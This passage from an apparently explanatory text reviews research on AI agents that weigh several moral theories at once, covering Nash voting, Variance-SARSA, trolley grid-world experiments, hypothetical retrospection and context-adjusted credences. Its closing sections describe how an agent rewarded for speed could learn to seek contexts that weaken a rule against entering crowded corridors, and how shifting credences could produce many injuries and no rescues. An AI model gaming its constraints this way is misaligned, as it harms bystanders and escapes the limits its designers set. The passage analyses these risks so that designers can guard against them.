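They also argue that people should treat moral doubts like factual ones, because people sometimes can't tell which kind they have. Someone may be sure that she must not eat a person but unsure whether a chicken is a person. She may not know whether this is because she knows too little about what chickens experience or because she can't decide what makes something a person. If only factual doubts mattered, she would have to find out which kind hers was before deciding whether to eat chicken.

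The case for hedging is strongest when hedging loses nothing on any theory the designer thinks might be right. That would be true if she ruled out the total and picked C, since choosing A would then risk a wrong with no possible gain. She needs neither a common unit nor exact credences for this argument, but it no longer holds if she again thinks the total might be right.

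## Agents that act on several moral theories at once

The designer in the last section chose once among three finished agents, but an agent has to choose at every step, and each choice affects which moral questions come up later in the episode. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained agents that weigh several theories as they act. They say nobody had built such an agent before, although Bogosian had discussed moral uncertainty in machines in a 2017 article.

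### A separate score for each theory

In place of a single reward, every theory $i$ has its own function $W_i(s,a,s')$, which gives the choiceworthiness of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and ending up in $s'$. The theory wants the agent to collect as much of this as possible over the episode. Its estimate of what an action will bring is

$$Q_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma_i^{\,t}\, W_i(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

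where the sum starts with action $a$ in situation $s$ and assumes that the agent afterwards follows the policy the theories have jointly arrived at. The discount factor $\gamma_i$ may differ from theory to theory, but the experiments set it to 1 for all of them. The designer fixes the credences in advance, from her own beliefs or from a survey.

If the theories shared a unit, the agent could train to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Without a shared unit, the agent's behaviour depends on how each theory's scores are scaled, which is the Scale Problem from the last section. Ecoffet and Lehman confirmed this by multiplying one theory's scores by ten, which changed what the agent did. They therefore developed two methods meant to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever its units.

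The first is Nash voting, which treats the theories as players in a game. Each theory has the same budget of votes for the episode, and at every step it can vote for or against each action by any amount. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory, takes the action with the highest total, and deducts the size of each theory's votes from that theory's budget. A theory that has used up its budget cannot vote again until the next episode. A neural network casts each theory's votes and learns to cast them to that theory's advantage while the other networks do the same. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing its strategy alone.

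The credences multiply the votes rather than the budgets so that a theory does not gain influence when the designer divides it into variants. Suppose instead that the credences set the budgets, with 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology, and that a vote of size $v$ uses $v^2$ of a budget. The theories can then cast votes of up to 0.77 and 0.63, so utilitarianism wins. If the designer divides deontology into two variants that agree about the case at hand, each has a budget of 0.2 and can cast a vote of 0.45. Together they cast 0.89 and win.

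Ecoffet and Lehman also considered drawing a theory at random, with probability equal to its credence, and having the agent follow it. They rejected this because the agent could end up following, for example, a theory with a credence of 0.1 per cent that says to shut down the internet forever. With one draw per episode, the chance of drawing this theory at least once in 1,000 episodes is 63 per cent.

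The second method, Variance-SARSA, computes each theory's votes directly from its preferences, which rules out tactical voting. It applies the equal-variance rule from the last section to the forecasts $Q_i(s,a)$, except that $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance between actions averaged over all the situations the agent meets. SARSA is a standard learning algorithm that updates its forecasts using the action the agent actually takes next. Each theory's forecast moves towards $W_i(s,a,s')+\gamma_i Q_i(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the joint policy's next action, which the theory may rate poorly.

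### The trolley experiments

The tests use small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for $X$ people, where $X$ varies between 1 and 10. The agent can let it run or walk to a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it hits someone else. In some versions the agent can also stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it. Utilitarianism counts everybody who comes to harm, while deontology counts only harm that the agent causes. The scores are:

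| Problem | Option | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Do nothing | $-X$ | 0 |
| | Switch (hits one) | −1 | −1 |
| Double | Do nothing | $-X$ | 0 |
| | Switch (hits two) | −2 | −1 |
| | Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Doomsday | Do nothing | $-X$ | 0 |
| | Switch (hits one) | −1 | −1 |
| | Trigger doomsday | −300 | −10 |

Ecoffet and Lehman trained one agent for ten million steps on each combination of method and problem, then mapped each agent's choices for 300 divisions of credence and 300 values of $X$.

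Under Nash voting, the stakes did not affect the outcome of the classic trolley problem. The theory with more credence won whether $X$ was 2 or 10. Only one decision in the episode matters, so each theory's voter uses its whole budget of votes there, however low the stakes. When an episode contained two trolley problems in a row and the second value of $X$ was unknown during the first, the agent's choice depended partly on $X$, because voters did better by saving votes for the second problem if the stakes in the first were low.

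The length of an episode therefore affects the agent's moral decisions here too. The two-problem version reset the scene after the first trolley but did not refill the budgets. If the engineers had ended the episode there, the more credible theory would have decided both problems, regardless of how many people were on the track.

Variance-SARSA took account of the stakes even with a single trolley, but only because $\sigma_i$ is an average over many situations. If the agent normalised each two-way decision separately, both theories would always vote with the same strength, and 10 lives would count for no more than 2. To show the size of this effect, the table gives the credence in utilitarianism above which the agent switches, in a simplified problem with a single choice where $X$ takes every value from 1 to 10 equally often. The figures are calculated to illustrate the rule and do not come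 from the trained agents.

| People on the track | Nash voting | Equal variances | Equal variances, with a doomsday option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 84% | 97% |
| 5 | 50% | 57% | 89% |
| 10 | 50% | 37% | 78% |

The last column shows the main flaw of Variance-SARSA, which the trained agents also displayed. Neither theory ever favors doomsday, but including it as an option makes the agent do nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have switched. Doomsday scores −300 for utilitarianism, so that theory now uses most of its voting strength against an option neither theory supports. In the simplified problem, its $\sigma$ grows from 2.6 to 140, while deontology's grows only from 0.5 to 4.5. Nash voting does not have this flaw. Designers could delete options that every theory rejects, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a third theory that favors doomsday would bring the option back,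 even if its credence were tiny.

In the double problem, switching is a natural compromise. It hits two people, which is nearly as good as pushing the man under utilitarianism and much less bad under deontology. Nash voting almost never chose to switch, because the stronger theory could always get its preferred option, though Nash voting sometimes did switch when the theories were trained without information about which opponent they faced. Variance-SARSA switched whenever the credences were fairly close, and more often as $X$ rose. In the single-choice version with $X=10$, it switched for any credence in utilitarianism between 14 and 80 per cent.

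A fourth problem puts a guard next to the large man, and the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push the man. Lying without pushing is the worst of the sensible options, because it breaks a rule and saves nobody. Agents trained with Q-learning, a common algorithm that assumes the best possible next action, often did this. The utilitarian vote went to lying because its value estimate assumed that utilitarianism would also decide the next step, but deontology then outvoted it. Agents trained with Variance-SARSA rarely make this mistake, because each theory's estimates are based on what the joint policy will actually do.

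The evidence behind these demonstrations is thin. Each map comes from one training run. Nash voting often failed to settle, and for the unstable runs Ecoffet and Lehman show the map they judged to best represent the equilibrium. They also construct a case in which Variance-SARSA can never settle. The agent's policy determines which situations it meets, those situations determine each theory's variance, and the variances determine the policy. In their example, adopting either of two actions gives a slight advantage to the theory that prefers the other.

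### Different harms, but the same sum

The agent is uncertain about which events are bad and how bad they are. For example, utilitarianism penalizes the agent for five deaths it could have prevented, while deontology doesn't. But under both theories, scores are added up over the steps of an episode, and a gamble is valued at its expected sum. The formula allows theories to differ in how they combine harms only through discounting. Because training optimizes the expected sum per episode, it also uses the mean across episodes for every theory.

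The designer with credences of 0.36 in the total, 0.32 in the mean and 0.32 in the maximum could therefore hardly use this system. For a fixed number of episodes, the total and the mean would count as one theory. The maximum couldn't be included at all, because no score for single steps adds up to the harm in the worst of a thousand episodes. The agent also can't reduce its uncertainty by asking a companion what is right, as the agent in "Cake or Death" could. Its credences stay where the designer set them, though she can change them without retraining because the networks take them as an input.

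A theory that sets a limit of $k$ violations per episode could take part after three changes:

1. The agent's description of its situation has to include the number of violations so far, as in Craftax. The forecasts of the other theories need it as well, since the joint policy now depends on it.
2. The new theory scores −1 on the step that takes the count from $k$ to $k+1$, and 0 on every other step.
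3. Its discount factor must be 1. The expected sum is then minus the probability that the episode breaks the limit.

In most situations the agent is nowhere near the limit, and this theory is indifferent between its actions. Suppose that in 1 per cent of situations one of two actions is certain to break the limit and the other keeps it. The variance in those situations is 0.25, so the average variance is 0.0025 and $\sigma$ is 0.05. The theory's votes there have size 0.5/0.05 = 10, while a rival theory with the same amount at stake in every situation has votes of size 1. The limit then prevails at any credence above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If the limit matters in only one situation in ten thousand, a credence of 1 per cent is enough.

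For a limit on killing, that may be welcome, because the theory has no effect until it matters and is then hard to overrule. But the calculation is the same for a trivial rule that seldom applies. The limit also becomes stronger as the agent gets better at keeping away from it, because the critical situations become rarer.

Even with these changes, a rival theory with high enough stakes can outvote the limit. The theory that imposes the limit would also permit a breach in one episode to prevent more breaches in others, as the gated utility in Craftax would. A limit on the agent's whole lifetime, or on its worst episode so far, needs a record that persists across resets, which in effect joins all the episodes into one.

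### Choices the agent could defend afterwards

*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) keeps expected choiceworthiness because, when theories disagree widely, an agent that follows only one of them is probably wrong. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) object that voting cannot easily compare a theory that scores actions with one that only permits or forbids them. Variance-SARSA removes arbitrary units, but it still needs a number from the theory that forbids. Kolker and colleagues replace the vote with a procedure by Sven Ove Hansson, whose principle of fair risk-taking was discussed earlier in the example of the two skiers.

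In Hansson's example, someone can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If he tosses and loses, he gets nothing, but he can still defend his choice because he had a good chance of something far better than an apple. If he takes the apple, he has to admit that he passed up that chance, so he should toss. Hansson avoids the word "regret", since people also regret decisions because of things they couldn't have known, and uses "negative retrospection" for cases where a decision looks faulty given what the person knew at the time.

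The program works as follows:

1. It takes a list of the possible futures of each action, with their probabilities. Words such as "probable" will do if nobody has exact figures.
2. It compares every future of one action with every future of the other, once for each moral principle.
3. It asks whether the first future turned out worse by that principle, and whether the first action also had worse prospects by it. If the answer to both is yes, it strikes out the first future as indefensible.
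4. It picks the action whose remaining futures have the highest total probability, which Kolker and colleagues call its acceptability.

One test case is a library system that could recommend a book to a student the day before a test. The system could identify the book as useful only by looking at what other students borrowed. If it recommends the book, the student passes with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the other students find out. If it doesn't, she passes with probability 0.3.

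| What counts | Expected value if it recommends | If it keeps quiet | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing (+1) | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing, and discovery (−1) | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing, and discovery (−5) | 0.29 | 0.30 | Keep quiet |
| Passing, and a ban on misusing data | 0.54 | 0.30 | Keep quiet |

In the last row, the ban rules out every future in which the system recommends the book, so recommending it has an acceptability of 0. The system therefore keeps quiet, which has an acceptability of 0.3 because the future in which the student fails is indefensible on consequentialist grounds.

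This program represents uncertainty about outcomes but assigns no credences to moral theories, and each principle can rule out futures on its own. Kolker and colleagues warn that combining incompatible theories this way may produce the disadvantages of both.

### Planning whether to steal insulin

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from the library system's single decision to sequences of decisions. Its Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process is a standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty, except that several moral theories replace the single reward. A second version adds a morally neutral goal that the agent should reach at the lowest cost. Users express preference or doubt between theories by ranking them, with ties allowed. The case study, an old problem in machine ethics, is whether to steal insulin for someone who needs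 it.

Planning of this kind is expensive. If the agent has two options at each step and chance then has two possible results, the number of complete plans explodes:

| Steps | Complete plans | Possible histories under each plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 128 | 8 |
| 4 | 32,768 | 16 |
| 5 | about 2.1 billion | 32 |

Comparing even two five-step plans means comparing 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs of histories for each theory. Kolker and colleagues therefore build their planner on AO*, a search method that uses estimates of future outcomes to avoid working out unpromising plans. Such a method needs to keep only the best plan from each situation when there is one reward, but with several theories it has to keep every plan that might still be best under some of them, so each added theory can make the search longer.

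An invented version of the insulin case shows how the 2023 procedure handles a conflict between two principles, to save lives and not to steal. A diabetic has run out of insulin, and her household robot can wait for the pharmacy or go to a neighbour who has a spare supply. If it goes and the neighbour is out, it will break in. She survives with probability 0.6 if the robot waits and 0.9 if it goes.

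If the robot waits, the future in which the diabetic dies is indefensible, so waiting has an acceptability of 0.6. If it goes, the futures with a theft are indefensible. When the neighbour is out with probability 0.2, going has an acceptability of 0.8, so the robot goes. When the neighbour is certainly out, going has an acceptability of 0, so the robot waits. It would still wait if the diabetic had only a 1 per cent chance of surviving without the insulin, because waiting would then have an acceptability of 0.01, which is more than 0.

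In general, the robot goes if a theft is less probable than a death from waiting. Acceptability depends only on probability, so a theft counts as much as a death. The procedure was meant to avoid putting incomparable things on one scale, but here it does so, with equal weights that nobody chose. Users of the 2025 planner could instead rank saving lives above property, but under a strict ranking even a tiny increase in the chance of survival would justify any number of thefts.

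The theories have more freedom to disagree about how harms combine than they do under voting, because the procedure evaluates whole histories. A user can set a limit of one violation per episode by forbidding the state "more than one violation so far". The planner must then distinguish situations with no violation, one, and more than one, which at most triples the number of situations. For a risk-averse theory, the third step could compare actions by CVaR rather than expected value.

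A limit may have little influence on the choice of policy even when it is included. Suppose a steady policy commits exactly one violation in every episode, and an erratic one commits two in 49 per cent of episodes and none in the rest. The steady policy averages 1 violation and the erratic one 0.98. A principle of minimising violations then rules out the steady policy's only future, because a clean episode was possible and the erratic policy had slightly better prospects. The limit rules out the erratic policy's bad episodes. The steady policy therefore has an acceptability of 0 and the erratic one 0.51, so the program picks the policy that breaks the limit in almost half its episodes. If the bad episodes make up 51 per cent, the erratic policy averages 1.02 violations and the steady policy wins by 1 to 0.49. The limit rules out about the same share of the erratic policy's episodes in both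 cases, yet a change of 0.04 in that policy's average reverses the result.

Across episodes the procedure has no more memory than the voting agents, since every decision problem starts from an initial state.

### Credences that shift with the situation

Both systems decide in advance how much each theory counts. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that this should depend on the circumstances. In their example, the firefighting robot of Szabo and colleagues enters a burning hospital in a country under blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin that could keep many diabetics alive if the blockade lasts, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The utilitarian case for the left room depends on predicting whether the blockade will last, which a small robot in a hurry can't do well, so on their view utilitarianism should count for less here. Other circumstances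 count against other theories. For example, a rule against vehicles in a park deserves less weight when an ambulance needs to get in, because the people who wrote it didn't consider that case.

They represent each circumstance by a number $g(x,t)$ above 0 and at most 1, which says how far one can rely on theory $t$ when it judges action $x$. One way to adjust the credence is to multiply,

$$c_x(t) \propto c(t)\,\prod_l g_l(x,t),$$

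and then rescale so that the credences for each action add up to 1. A more cautious way uses the smallest of the numbers instead of their product. Suppose utilitarianism starts at 0.6 and deontology at 0.4, and that the robot's utilitarian verdict on the left room has a reliability of 0.1. For that room, utilitarianism drops to 0.13 by the first method and 0.2 by the second. For the right room it stays at 0.6.

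In the worked example, utilitarianism gives the left room 1 and the right room 0, and deontology gives them 0 and 3. With the cautious adjustment, the expected values are 0.2 for the left room and 1.2 for the right, so the robot saves the patient. It would also do so without the adjustment, since the original credences give 0.6 and 1.2.

In their next example, the adjustment does change the decision. The left room scores higher under both versions of utilitarianism that the robot believes in, by 1 to 0 under one and 4 to 3 under the other. After the adjustment, the left room scores 2.2 and the right room 2.61, so the robot goes right, even though that room scores lower under every theory it believes in. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with both of their adjustments. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined,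 and they don't regard it as a defect.

It looks more like one because the robot's choice depends on each theory's zero point. If the second theory scored the rooms 1 and 0 instead of 4 and 3, it would prefer the left room by just as much, but the totals would be 1 and 0 and the robot would go left. Adding a constant to a theory's scores can change the choice when each action has its own credences, but not when all actions share the same credences, because then every action gains equally. The method therefore needs a meaningful zero point for every theory. Centring each theory on its average, as Variance-SARSA does, would prevent the reversal in this example.

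The robot could also handle the blockade more simply. It doesn't know how long the blockade will last, and a utilitarian already accounts for such factual doubts in the probabilities used to calculate expected value. Lowering the credence in utilitarianism treats a bad forecast as evidence against a moral theory. Adjusting the credence makes more sense in the ambulance case, where the doubt is about the rule itself.

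### Picking the theory that suits

Szabo and Modgil prove that, for any starting credences and any desired result, some context produces that result. They need this for their theorem, but it also means that the adjustments alone don't limit how far credence in a theory can rise or fall, so whoever assesses the context decides how much each theory counts. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that agents ought to adjust their credences in these two ways.

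The danger is greatest if the agent can influence the context. A delivery robot might have a credence of 0.6 in a rule against entering crowded corridors and 0.4 in a theory that favours entering. If entering scores −1 on the rule and +1 on the other theory, and waiting scores 0 on both, the robot waits, because 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. In unfamiliar places the rule has a reliability of 0.5, so its credence drops to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or about 0.43. Entering then scores about +0.14, so the robot enters. If the robot also earns a reward for fast deliveries, it may learn to take unfamiliar routes. This can happen without any intention to escape the rule, because training reinforces whatever makes deliveries faster.

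The voting agents have a milder form of the same weakness. Under Nash voting, a theory might gain if its votes steer the agent into situations where other theories use up theirs. Ecoffet and Lehman raised this possibility but didn't test it. Under Variance-SARSA, the policy affects which situations arise and therefore how strongly each theory votes.

If an agent's credences shift between episodes, its conduct over many episodes can be something no theory would accept. Suppose that in 500 episodes an agent can finish its task sooner by hurting one person in order to spare two others, and that in another 500 it could stop to rescue someone but would finish late. Utilitarianism permits the injuries and requires the rescues, while the deontology of the trolley experiments forbids the injuries but doesn't require the rescues. If the context gives utilitarianism the higher credence in the first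 group and deontology the higher credence in the second, the agent can cause 500 injuries and rescue no one, even though the theory with the higher credence permits what it does in each episode.

A designer can make this harder by fixing the reliability numbers before training and basing them on measurements the agent can't affect, such as the hardware's computing speed. She shouldn't base them on unfamiliarity or lack of time, because the agent can seek out unfamiliar situations and run short of time by working slowly. She also has to compare the adjusted credences across episodes with how much speed or reward the agent would have lost by following each theory, since she would notice nothing wrong if she checked one episode at a time.
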